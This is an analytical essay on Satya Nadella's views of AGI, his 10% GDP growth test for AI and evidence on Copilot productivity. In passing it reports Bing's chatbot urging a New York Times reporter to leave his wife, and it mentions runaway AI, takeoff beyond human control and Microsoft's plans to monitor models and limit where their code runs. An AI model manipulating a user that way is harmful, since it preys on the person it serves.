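# Satya Nadella on AGI and AI's economic impact before February 2025

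## The growth test of February 2025

Under Satya Nadella, its chief executive since 2014, Microsoft has become one of the world's largest spenders on artificial intelligence. In February 2025 he proposed a growth test for AI, which was whether the world economy started growing at 10% a year. He dismissed companies' declarations that they had reached AGI.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. It has no agreed definition. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, a news report on his remarks, describes AGI as general-purpose systems that will take over much of cognitive work. Nadella's interviewer meant something stricter, a machine that automates all of it. A good part of the disagreement in the interview comes from this difference.

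Nadella prefers to describe AI as a general-purpose technology. Economists use the term for technologies, such as steam power and electricity, that most of the economy comes to use and that change how other work gets done. Their benefits tend to come slowly because firms have to reorganize around them. Their spread into everyday use is called diffusion.

Microsoft's stake in AGI runs largely through OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when it was a nonprofit research lab with a new for-profit arm. It made a much larger investment in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, and TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025) puts Microsoft's commitment at $13.5 billion. Microsoft supplied computing power through Azure, its cloud business, and got the right to build OpenAI's models into its own products. In Madrona's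 *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet* (2025), the transcript of a talk he gave to the Seattle venture capital firm, Nadella says the two first worked together while OpenAI was training AI to play the video game Dota 2. He says Microsoft made its real bet when OpenAI turned to language, and that he became more convinced when he saw an OpenAI model complete programmers' code. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI also tied some of its rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so Nadella had a commercial reason to care who gets to declare it.

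### What Nadella told Patel

In *Satya Nadella* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had opened this part of the conversation by citing Microsoft's reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year. He said it would reach $130 billion in about four years if the trend held, and asked what the company would do with all that intelligence. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for, before Microsoft's revenue, was growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the total output of an economy). He said people who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution should want growth to match, and gave his figures: "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%."

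Nadella said the big winners would be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies that sell it. In a remark that made headlines, he said, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." Developers score their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and they can raise a score without making the model more useful. Nadella said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%.

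Patel asked why, in that case, Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella replied that supply and demand have to meet at some point, and that he uses the revenue from customers running AI models as a "governor" on how much to build. When Patel pointed out that the railway builders of the Industrial Revolution had not waited for ticket sales, Nadella replied that "there was a lot of money lost."

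That answer is sensible for someone with shareholders, but it makes the 10% hard to read as a forecast. Patel's page says Nadella "does believe in 10% economic growth", which seems too strong. Nadella named 10% as what success would look like, gave no date for it, and was not spending as if he expected it soon.

Patel later raised a more awkward objection, about labor. He argued that growth of 10% a year soon means tens of trillions of dollars in new output, while all the wages in the world come to about $60 trillion. To get gains on that scale, AI would have to automate or supplement human work very significantly, which sounds a lot like AGI. If he is right, the growth test presupposes the AGI that Nadella was dismissing. Nadella did not dispute the arithmetic but turned to politics. Citing the labor economist David Autor, he said a democracy cannot stay stable if capital earns a return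 and labor earns none, so society will have to revalue the 60% of the economy that goes to labor. Work that commands high pay today may become a commodity, and people may come to value other things more, such as the help of a physical therapist. He acknowledged that this might be naive.

Near the end, Patel asked Nadella whether AGI is "a thing", meaning something that automates anything anybody can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the definition because "cognitive labor is not a static thing." An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) might sort his email, and his job would then become reviewing the three drafts that matter. He said AI "may" eventually do that second task too, but by then there would be a third.

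A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, takes answers like this to mean that he does not expect AGI any time soon. That goes beyond what he said in the transcript. He conceded that AI might move up to the next task and the one after it, but denied that the list of tasks ever runs out. That view is compatible with AGI arriving in two years or in fifty.

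Patel replied that horses can still do things cars cannot, yet almost nobody employs them. New tasks may well keep appearing without humans being the cheapest way to do them. Nadella answered that people have valued "cognitive labor" in today's narrow sense for only about 200 years and can do much else. His argument depends on why an AI able to do the first two tasks would be slow to learn the third, and on who would pay people for the other things they can do, but he explained neither.

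### The numbers

Nadella's growth figures do not set a single threshold. The 10% is for the world, and the 5% is for the developed world after inflation. He did not specify an economy for the 7%, or say whether the 10% and the 7% include inflation. If inflation is 3%, nominal growth of 10% is about 7% in real terms, so those two figures might be the same target. That is a charitable reading, and it does not explain the 5%.

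The choice matters a great deal because growth compounds. An economy growing at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2% and a little over seven at 10%. In 35 years, an economy growing at 10% reaches 28 times its starting size.

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nadella, for the world | 7.3 |
| 7% | Nadella, economy unspecified | 10.2 |
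| 5% | Nadella, for the developed world after inflation | 14.2 |
| 3.4% | IMF, actual world growth in 2025 after inflation | 20.7 |
| 1.9% | IMF, actual growth in advanced economies in 2025 after inflation | 36.8 |

Nadella had suggested to Patel that the developed world grows at 2%, "and if you adjust for inflation it's zero?" Published growth rates are normally already adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts real growth in the advanced economies at 1.8% in 2024 and 1.9% in 2025, so his 2% was about right, but subtracting inflation again was a mistake. Inflation is reported separately. IMF forecasts for 2026, reproduced by the Australian Industry Group (2026), a business association, put growth in the advanced economies at 1.7% and inflation at 3.0%.

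Nadella put it as a question and said he was not an economist. Still, the slip makes the developed world look stagnant when it is growing slowly, and it obscures how large an increase he was asking for. Raising the developed world's growth rate from its actual 1.8% to 5% would not quite triple it. Raising world growth to 10% would roughly triple it, which is less than the "10x or 5x" that Patel mentioned in passing.

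Patel calculated that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would add $10 trillion in the first year. The IMF's figure for 2024 is $111.6 trillion, which makes the first year's gain about $11 trillion. The world economy was already growing by 2.9% a year at market exchange rates, or a little over $3 trillion, so AI would have to add about $8 trillion in the first year and more in the second.

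Nadella's figures don't specify how long the growth must last, which is a real gap in the test. The advanced economies grew by 6.1% in 2021, above his 5%, because they were recovering from a 3.9% fall in the first year of the pandemic. Very fast growth is also not a sure sign of new technology. Ethiopia averaged 10.1% a year from 2008 to 2017 and China 8.3%, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used. A usable version of the test would require a sustained rise in growth in economies that have no richer countries to catch up with.

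### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

A month after the Patel interview, on March 18, 2025, Nadella returned to the subject at the annual meeting of Madrona, the Seattle firm. Asked to elaborate on GDP as a way to judge AI, he said "my formula for when can we say AGI has arrived" was the developed world growing at 10%. He now applied the 10% figure to the developed world, for which he had asked only 5% in February. He also now used growth to define AGI, whereas in February he had proposed looking at growth instead of AGI. GeekWire (2025), a Seattle technology news site, compared the new figure with American growth of 2.8% in 2024.

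He added that 10% "may have been the peak of industrial revolution", but economic historians generally put British growth in those decades at around 2% a year or less. The period stood out because growth was sustained. Meeting a 10% test would therefore take much faster growth than the Industrial Revolution produced.

In the Madrona talk, Nadella also gave his reasons for using growth as the measure. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers and needs to earn roughly $100 billion a year on them. Its customers will pay that only if they get several times as much value in return, and he argued that value on that scale requires broad economic growth. He thought the "social permission" to invest such sums would also have to come from productivity gains across many sectors.

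This is a good enough argument for looking at the wider economy, but not for the 10% figure. If "multiples" means five, customers need $500 billion of value, which is under half a percent of world output. Patel's second interview, also titled *Satya Nadella* (2025), mentions $500 billion as the big cloud companies' total spending. Five times that is $2.5 trillion, or a bit over 2% of world output, which would be a large gain but not 10% every year.

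In that second interview, from November 2025, Nadella said that growth in the Industrial Revolution showed up only after about 70 years of diffusion, and that he hoped AI would compress that kind of change into 20 or 25 years. This is hard to reconcile with the March formula. If growth trails the technology by decades, an AI that met Patel's definition could exist for a long time before it passed the growth test.

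Nadella gave his fullest later statement of this test at Hard Fork Live, a stage edition of the New York Times technology podcast recorded in San Francisco and released on June 12, 2026. In the cleaned transcript, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), he complains about companies that boast of what their model can do while "the economy is growing at 2%". He said that was "not going to end well" unless growth picked up and spread widely, as it had with electricity. The 2% figure fairly describes growth in rich countries, and this time he did not mention inflation.

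The hosts reminded him of the 10% growth figure and asked whether it looked any closer. According to the full transcript from Hard Fork (2026), he first talked about how hard it is to spread even a powerful technology and how much firms have to change. He then gave what he called the equation for 10% growth. Companies pay for AI by the token, a small chunk of text, and the cost of one more token has to match the value it produces. If that happens, he said, "10% is definitely going to happen."

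It is hard to see why, since any well-run firm buys an input until the last unit is just worth its price, and firms do this with electricity and office space in economies growing at 2%. A manager can use the rule to decide when to stop buying tokens, but how fast the economy grows depends on how much value the tokens create before that point, which the equation doesn't include. World growth has not moved toward the threshold. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for the year.

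Nadella's views on work had changed little. He told the Hard Fork audience that new "meta work" would appear, such as supervising a hundred software agents, and that people would earn wages for it. By November 2026 his tone was darker. In Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which quotes The Verge, he calls himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who has come to believe in AGI, in the sense that he expects it to raise questions about how the whole economy is organized. He said that if there is "only capital and there's no labor", then "that's not an economy."

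### Four parts of the test

Nadella could have held any one of these positions before February 2025 without holding the others, so each needs to be checked separately against the earlier record.

1. **Refusal of self-declared milestones.** AI companies do not get to announce AGI on their own authority. Doubting that AGI is near, or finding the term vague, is a weaker position and would not count as the same thing.
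2. **Growth as the measure.** The way to judge AI is by what happens to output across the economy. Plenty of executives have predicted that AI will raise GDP. Saying that AI has not arrived until GDP rises is a different claim, and a riskier one for somebody selling it.
3. **A numerical threshold.** There is a figure, 10% in the version people remember, below which the big claims for AI have not come true. An earlier match would need a number that he used as a pass mark.
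4. **New human work replaces automated work.** Cognitive labor shifts as machines take over parts of it, and people move on to something else that pays. Growth alone cannot confirm this one, since an economy could grow at 10% while most of the gains went to the owners of data centers.

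## Answers to interviewers who asked about AGI

### The "new species" line

Nadella made his boldest early statement about AI in his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*, published two years before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. He wrote that "one might also say" people were "birthing a new species" whose intelligence "may have no upper limits." The opening words are a hedge that let him raise the idea without quite asserting it.

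Patel read the sentence back to him in February 2025 and asked whether superhuman intelligence would come in his time as chief executive. Nadella neither defended nor withdrew the sentence, but remarked that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also talks of a new species. He said that people have to be able to trust AI before anyone claims "something as big as a species", and that the law will do the most to slow it. Legal systems assume that humans own property, have rights and carry liability, so nobody can deploy a powerful AI today unless a human takes responsibility for it. He said an AI takeoff, in which systems improve so fast that people lose control of them, "may be a real problem", but that the courts would step in first and no society would let a person escape blame by saying that the AI did it.

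Patel objected that there are many societies, and one of them might have more permissive laws. Nadella gave the rather weak answer that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states. Liability restrains a company that sells AI to customers, but it does much less to restrain a laboratory that builds a very capable system and keeps it for its own use, and it doesn't affect whether anyone is able to build one.

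Patel then asked again whether superhuman intelligence would be the biggest thing Nadella did in his career, supposing the legal problems were solved during his tenure. This time Nadella talked about labor's share of the economy, and again he did not say yes, no or "I don't know."

### Three interviews in 2023

Nadella showed the same habit in his 2023 interviews, except the first. Microsoft launched its AI version of the Bing search engine on February 7, and Tony Dokoupil of CBS asked him that week about "runaway AI", which Fortune (2023) explained as AI that becomes more intelligent than humans and dominates its creators. Nadella accepted the premise, saying that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened and that the way to deal with it was "to make sure it never runs away" (CBS News, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on challenging Google*).

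That is circular, but Nadella went on to say that companies should first use powerful models where "humans, unambiguously, unquestionably, are in charge." There, they should study the models and make them safer and, over time, easier to explain before considering other uses. This is a reasonable plan for introducing a product, but he did not say how likely he thought runaway AI was, or how anyone would know a model was ready for the next stage.

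He also told CBS that AI has to be aligned with human preferences and that this requires putting it "out there in the real world". These aims conflict, because learning from a public release means making mistakes in public. Within days, Bing's chatbot urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Patel brought this up in 2025 and asked what Nadella would do differently when the system was far more capable. His answer was more concrete than in 2023. He said Microsoft would set aside computing power for alignment research, monitor models while they ran and limit what they could do, for instance by controlling where the code they wrote could run.

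Nadella was not persuaded by the March 2023 open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause development. NBC Philadelphia quotes him as saying that AI was "moving fast in the right direction" and that keeping humans in the loop was "a design choice" Microsoft had made. Microsoft could later change that choice, and other companies could choose differently.

Steven Levy interviewed Nadella for WIRED in June 2023, under the headline *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Is Betting Everything on AI*. Levy asked about the part of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI that dealt with AGI. Nadella said that if this turned out to be humanity's last invention, then "all bets are off." The idea of a last invention goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, because it would do the inventing from then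 on. Nadella added that people would disagree about what counted as such a machine and when it had arrived, and that governments would want a say. He said he was setting the matter aside because it would come up only with superintelligence.

Nadella's June 2023 answer has something in common with his later objection to companies declaring AGI for themselves. He already saw that no one had settled who gets to decide whether AGI has been reached. But he treated this as an open question about a remote possibility, and he did not criticize anyone for claiming to have reached AGI.

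Levy then asked directly whether Nadella agreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AGI was going to happen. Nadella said he was much more focused on the benefits. He was haunted by how late the industrial revolution had reached the part of the world where he grew up, in India, and he wanted something bigger that would do for everyone what industry had done for the West. So he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", even quickly, because it would mean abundance for eight billion people.

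Nadella's answer is a clear and probably sincere account of what he hopes for, but Levy had asked whether AGI would come, not whether it would be welcome. Steam power, his own example, made some countries rich and took generations to reach others. The abundance he expects therefore depends on AGI spreading in a way that steam power did not, and he gave no reason why it would. His answer is also hard to reconcile with what he told CBS four months earlier, unless he thought of AGI and runaway AI as quite separate things. Someone who believes runaway AI would be a real problem has at least some cause to worry about AGI arriving quickly.

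In December 2023, Steve Inskeep of the American public broadcaster NPR asked Nadella whether an AI might one day think it was smarter than him and could run Microsoft better. Nadella said that Microsoft's Copilot already helped him write better emails and remember what people had said in meetings (Inskeep, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*). When Inskeep pressed him on whether the prospect troubled him, Nadella said he had no fear of "some technology replacing me" and hoped technology would take the drudgery out of work.

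Nadella had answered the question about worry without saying whether he expected the moment to come. In February 2025, Patel asked whether an AI could ever have the judgment to sit on Microsoft's board, a version of the question he thought Nadella might answer "without embarrassment". Nadella described a software agent in Teams, Microsoft's meeting program, that could keep board members on topic. Both interviewers had asked about an AI that could do the work of the people at the top of the company, and Nadella answered both by describing a feature that helps those people.

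Inskeep also asked whether the almost religious fervor of people working on AI might lead everyone astray. Nadella said they had the right balance, then turned to economics. He said inflation-adjusted growth was very low all around the world, so "we need a new factor of production" (a basic input such as labor or capital). He was already bringing up real growth in answer to a question about belief in AI 14 months before the growth test, but he gave no number and did not propose growth as the way to tell whether AI had arrived. When Inskeep asked about people losing work, Nadella said new jobs would appear, and gave the example of staff in shops and hospitals who could build software by describing it in English and might earn more for it.

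### Davos and the word "artificial"

On January 17, 2024, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Nadella and Altman at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Both men had reason to be careful at the time. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November and taken him back within days, and Nadella had supported him throughout. The Economist (2024) reported that Microsoft was said to own 49% of OpenAI and that regulators in the European Union and Britain were examining the relationship. The magazine found the pair "for the most part, singing from the same hymn sheet." Its podcast page, *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision*, says they discussed how AI that outperforms people might affect productivity and how to keep the technology from threatening humanity's existence.

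Altman made the memorable remarks about AGI. VentureBeat quotes him as saying, "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means", and predicting that when it came the world would "freak out for two weeks" before people went back to their lives. This was a softer tone for Altman, whose company exists to build AGI. It also made Nadella's vagueness less conspicuous, since even the head of OpenAI said the term no longer had an agreed meaning.

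A commentator's post on the conversation, *And will it double IT spend to 10% of the World GDP?*, quotes Nadella rounding world output up to $100 trillion. The 10% in its title is the share of output that goes to information technology, not a growth rate, so it isn't an early version of the growth test. Spending on computers and software could double as a share of the economy while growth stayed at 3%.

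In May 2024 Nadella told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that "artificial intelligence" was an unfortunate name and that he would have preferred "different intelligence". He disliked talk that made AI sound human, and regarded it as a tool. These remarks are a better guide to his thinking than most of his answers on AGI. Most definitions of AGI measure AI by how closely it approaches a human mind, which is not a natural measure for someone who sees AI as a different kind of thing. His view does not settle what AI will be able to do, however, because a tool that works nothing like a human accountant can still do all the accounts.

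### Was he reluctant to define AGI?

Nadella's answers to Dokoupil, Levy and Inskeep don't show that he refused to define AGI, because none of them asked for a definition. Dokoupil asked about a danger, Levy asked whether AGI would happen, and Inskeep asked about a machine that thought it could replace him. Patel did offer Nadella a definition in February 2025, a machine able to do all cognitive labor. Nadella rejected it, saying that such labor keeps changing. Earlier in the same interview, he had told Patel that the real benchmark was economic growth, and in his Madrona talk in March 2025 he made growth his formula for saying when AGI has arrived. He never described what an AGI would be able to do, and the growth formula doesn't require him to.

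He was much more reluctant to make a forecast. Levy, Inskeep and Patel each asked him, in some form, whether very powerful AI was coming. His closest answer was "it may", about whether AI would manage the harder parts of his email. There are good reasons for such reluctance, since forecasts of AGI have a poor record and investors and regulators scrutinize what the head of a listed company says. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI also gave the question a commercial meaning. Even so, he could have said, at little risk, that he didn't know.

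Nadella also sometimes changed the subject to benefits, as he did once with Levy and twice with Inskeep. With Dokoupil, he stayed on the danger and said what he would do about it. With Patel, he turned to obstacles such as courts and wages.

These interviews are good evidence of the position Nadella would hold when pressed and of which questions he preferred not to answer, but poor evidence of what he privately believed. NPR published only part of its conversation, edited for length, so an apparent evasion may be partly a result of the editing. Incentives are a larger problem, as Nadella himself explained in November 2025. When Patel asked whether he believed the AI laboratories' revenue projections, he said there were "all kinds of incentives right now" and that a laboratory raising money has to put some numbers out. A chief executive who sells AI to cautious companies also has an incentive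 to call it a useful tool.

### His answers after the growth test

In October 2025, according to TBPN Digest, Nadella said that he and Altman agreed the term AGI had become "nonsensical". This went further than his remark in February, when he had applied that word to companies that announce they have reached AGI.

The next month Nadella gave Patel a second interview, co-hosted by Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel asked why Nadella sounded so different from people who say AGI is coming. Nadella said AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution but was still in its "early innings". He said the scaling laws, by which models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, seemed to be holding. He liked the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Raj Reddy's metaphor that AI should be either a guardian angel or a "cognitive amplifier".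 He said people could get "very mystical" about AI, but he viewed it as a tool.

Dwarkesh Patel then returned to the question Inskeep had asked in 2023. He set definitions aside and asked who would collect the profit if, in five or twenty years, a machine produced "Satya tokens", output that Microsoft's board valued as highly as Nadella's own. For the third time, Nadella declined to discuss a machine that could do his job. He replied that it depended on what economic growth and the firm would look like, then talked about how slowly the Industrial Revolution had spread.

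Later in the interview, Patel described a model that reaches human level and keeps learning at work. Copies of it would do every job in the economy and share what they learned, putting the model ahead of every rival. Nadella said that if one model were deployed everywhere and saw all the data, "that's game set match and you shut shop." But he did not expect that to happen. He said companies were using several models, much as they use several kinds of database, and that no single model would win in every field, country and type of business at once.

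The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* misreports what Nadella said in this exchange. He was disputing that one company would own the market, which is compatible with human-level AI because five competing companies could each build it. Minutes earlier he had said that Microsoft was building a "superintelligence team" and would do research toward the five to eight breakthroughs still needed on the "march towards superintelligence". The post still has a point, because Nadella compared models to databases, and companies use several databases because each suits a different job. A system that could learn any job would not be like that, so his comparison works only if models remain more specialized than the one Patel had described.

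Patel also tried to summarize Nadella's position, saying that he seemed to expect slow and uneven progress in the short term, but in the long term seemed to think the people who talk about AGI were right, and that Altman would be right eventually. Patel then asked what a cloud company should do if it expects in 2040 what Altman expects in three years. Nadella didn't correct the summary, and answered that the company should treat the computing power it uses for research as an R&D expense and build the rest to meet demand. He passed up a clear opportunity to say he didn't believe in AGI, though his answer was not a forecast that it would arrive.

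He also went further than in 2023, when he told CBS that AI should first be used where humans were unquestionably in charge. He now described two futures for office work. In one, a person steers a Copilot and its agents. In the other, a company gives an AI agent its own computer to work "fully autonomously", and Microsoft sells the storage, security and identity systems the agent needs. This didn't contradict the CBS answer, which had left room for "other forms of usage" later. But autonomous agents were now part of a business plan, and he didn't say which of his 2023 conditions the models had met.

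Nadella said he was "AGI-pilled" a year later, in November 2026, at a roundtable with reporters after the keynote of Microsoft's Ignite conference. According to The Verge, quoted at length by Slashdot, he had been responding to questions about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which was adding products that compete with Microsoft Office. So he had a commercial reason to find a dominant AI company alarming. He had raised a similar concern in a June essay, arguing that if a few models take all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it." Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, pointed out that Nadella's proposed remedy would conveniently have firms everywhere relying on companies like Microsoft.

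In 2025 Nadella had treated the single all-learning model as a hypothetical and listed reasons it would not happen. In 2026 he talked about it at length as a danger to democracy. "The model has no limits," he said, by which he meant that its owner could move into health care or finance, or even "take over the government." He asked what a firm would be for if "all of human capital collapses into token capital", meaning that the value of what employees know passes into AI systems. In February 2025 he had been confident that people would always have a next task to move on to. In 2026 he was worried enough about this collapse to say that no one could win an election in such an economy.

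Nadella did not concede that AGI exists, say when it will come, or say that companies may now declare it. He also did not drop growth as the measure. The label usually implies a belief that AGI is coming soon, but he applied it only to the question of how to organize the economy. This still suggests he thought AGI could arrive, since few people would worry about organizing an economy around something they thought would never come. Asked whether models like Claude are conscious, he said, "I don't think so," and that he was not dogmatic about it. He said the most important issue was how to spread the technology broadly through the economy.

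## Public claims about copilots, productivity and GDP

Nadella talked about productivity much more readily than about AGI. He was discussing it on stage by 2015, four years before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, and those talks already contain much of the reasoning behind the growth test. But his early attitude to economic statistics was very different from the one he took in February 2025.

### Productivity before ChatGPT

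At a breakfast panel held by the consulting firm BCG at Davos in January 2016, the moderator asked when digital technology would show up in productivity figures. According to BCG's *Producing Digital Gains at Davos*, Nadella said he had been asking himself, "What is the electricity of this revolution?" His answer was data and the intelligence people draw from it, which "should impact our productivity, whether or not it is properly measured."

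That last clause is close to the opposite of the growth test, because if the benefits can be real and still be missing from the statistics, no GDP figure could count against the technology. It was a respectable view at the time. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher on the same panel, pointed out that Wikipedia doesn't appear in the productivity numbers. By 2025 Nadella had dropped this argument and was telling AI companies to look at GDP.

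He was also gloomier about work in 2016. He told the panel that to have a real job, "you've got to be smarter than the machine or cheaper than the machine", and that machines were becoming both smarter and cheaper. He proposed retraining radiologists as well as factory workers, and teaching everyone "computational thinking", but didn't explain why people who learned it would stay ahead of the machines.

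*Hit Refresh* contains a formula for growth, which Founding Fuel's *Building tech as if people mattered*, a review of the book, reproduces:

∑ (Education + Innovation) × Intensity of Tech Use = Economic Growth

Nadella meant the formula as advice to governments. Shortform's *The Importance of Technology in Society*, a summary of the book, says he wanted them to apply education and innovation to their main industries, open up internet and cloud access, let new technology in quickly and teach digital skills. The terms have no units, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula. Its one real claim is that good schools and inventive companies do little for a country that barely uses the technology, because their effect is multiplied by technology use. This argument about diffusion is convenient for a company that sells cloud services. The formula presents growth as the reward for adopting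 technology, but doesn't require any particular growth rate.

### The copilot framing

Nadella described AI as a way to assist people before Microsoft had a product called Copilot. At a 2015 conference, he told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that AI was inevitable and that he saw it as "augmentation". In O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016), Nadella says the question is how to design in a human "so that the human gets more leverage." GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft bought in 2018, later introduced the name with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. A copilot assists a pilot who stays in command, unlike an autopilot, which flies the plane alone.

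Nadella explained the name Copilot to Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, at Davos in January 2023. He said he liked it because it "helps put the pilot in charge", according to the transcript in Tobin's *Davos 23* (2023). His example was Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had led work on Tesla's Autopilot and who said Copilot was generating 80% of his code. Nadella called this "80% leverage".

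The World Economic Forum's press release, *Satya Nadella Says AI Golden Age Is Here* (2023), reported this as a coder becoming 80% more productive. But the share of lines that Copilot writes does not measure the gain in productivity, because programmers also spend time designing, reading and testing code. If Copilot had done 80% of Karpathy's work, he would have been five times as productive.

Nadella's other example was a farmer in rural India who asked a chatbot, in a local language, about a government program. The chatbot told him to go to a web portal. He refused and told it to do the job for him, which it did. A developer had built it from speech recognition software, government documents and one of OpenAI's GPT models. (The Forum's transcript expands GPT as "General Purpose Technology", but Nadella was talking about the model.)

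Nadella used the story to show how quickly AI was spreading, saying that the internet had taken perhaps 30 years to spread around the world, while a model from the American West Coast had reached an Indian village within months. But he had seen a demonstration, and a developer can build one long before most farmers have anything like it. The story also fits the copilot framing badly, because the farmer wanted someone else to deal with the portal, not help with using it.

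During 2023 Microsoft extended the Copilot name to its Office programs, Windows and its security software. Nadella introduced the Office version that March, promising a new wave of productivity growth. It cost $30 per user per month, and Kahn (2024) reported in *Satya Nadella has made Microsoft 10 times more valuable in his decade* that some customers balked. Yet an employee who costs $40 an hour would need to save only 45 minutes a month to cover the price. The customers' hesitation suggests that some firms doubted they could turn saved minutes into money, though budgets also matter.

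### Measured time savings

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou et al., 2023) provides the best early evidence on GitHub Copilot, from a randomized experiment with 95 professional programmers recruited through a freelancing site. About half got Copilot, and everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a saving of 55.8%.

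That effect is large, but the experiment was small and the estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. The task, writing a web server from scratch, is also a common exercise with no existing code to understand. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

Gains in ordinary work have been smaller and less consistent. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2024) combined field experiments on nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and found that those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.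 The tools in that study are long out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason for caution about claims like Karpathy's, which rest on the user's own impression.

Even a reliable time saving leads to a much smaller percentage gain in GDP. In its report on Nadella's February speech in Mumbai, Microsoft (2024) said early users of Copilot in Office were 29% faster at a series of tasks such as searching, writing and summarizing. This table treats that as 29% less time, and its other percentages are illustrative.

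| Step | Assumption | Saving as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the tasks themselves | 29% | 29% of task time |
| Share of the working day spent on them | 25% | 7.3% of the day |
| Share of all wages paid to people in such jobs | 40% | 2.9% of wages |
| Wages as a share of total output | 60% | 1.7% of output |
| Share of these workers who use the tool | 50% | 0.9% of output |

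The 29% time saving amounts to less than 1% of output. If that gain takes ten years to arrive, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. Even this assumes that workers spend all the saved time on equally valuable work.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used this method, which economists call task accounting, to estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. He assumed that firms would profitably automate about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and save about 14% of the cost of each. The accounting firm PwC is far more optimistic. In its 2025 scenarios, summarized in The Exchange Asia's *Artificial Intelligence Could Boost Global GDP by Up to 15 Percentage Points*, AI adds as much as 15 percentage points to world output by 2035, which would raise annual growth by about one point, from around 3% to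 4%.

The result depends heavily on what AI can do, and a more capable system would change the first two rows of the table. If AI did those office jobs completely, at no cost, everyone adopted it and all the displaced workers found equally productive work, output would rise by roughly a third, before counting any extra investment. Over ten years, that is a little under 3% a year on top of the growth that would have happened anyway. An economy growing at 10% a year would reach 2.6 times its starting size in the same period. Patel's objection therefore looks right, because AI would have to take over much more than office work to reach 10% growth by saving labor.

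### Rewiring the factory

Task accounting holds the organization of work fixed. Nadella's main economic argument is that AI will change how work is organized, much as electricity did in factories. When factory owners first bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, and gained little. Large gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the motors went on sale, when owners had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order the work required.

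At Davos in January 2024, Nadella made a similar argument about office work, using the personal computer as a precedent. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he says he can hardly imagine how a multinational company made a forecast before email and spreadsheets. He said PCs had changed the forecasting process itself, and he expected copilots to change documents and workflow in the same way.

He also expected this to happen fast. He said cloud computing had taken 10 or 15 years to spread and AI might take five or fewer. That is plausible for access, since people already have phones and internet connections. But firms may take longer to reorganize, and in the factory comparison most of the gain comes from reorganizing. By November 2025 he was hoping for 20 or 25 years.

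To support the comparison, Nadella cited Robert Gordon, an economist well known for doubting that information technology does much for productivity. Even Gordon, he said, accepts that PCs showed up in the statistics. But according to Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), Gordon sees the fast growth just before 2004 as a one-time gain from installing computers across the economy. On that view, if AI is "very much like the PC generation", as Nadella told Schwab, growth should rise for some years and then fall back.

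Some inventions, like the light bulb, raise the level of output but stop adding to growth once everyone has them, while others, like the electric motor, keep prompting further inventions. Nadella's case for putting AI in the second group rested on its use in science. He told Schwab that Microsoft and an American national laboratory had used AI to find a new material and make a battery with 70% less lithium, and he talked of compressing 250 years of chemistry into 25. This is the stronger part of his argument, because a faster flow of discoveries could lift growth for as long as it lasted, but a single battery is weak evidence that AI will speed up discovery in this way.

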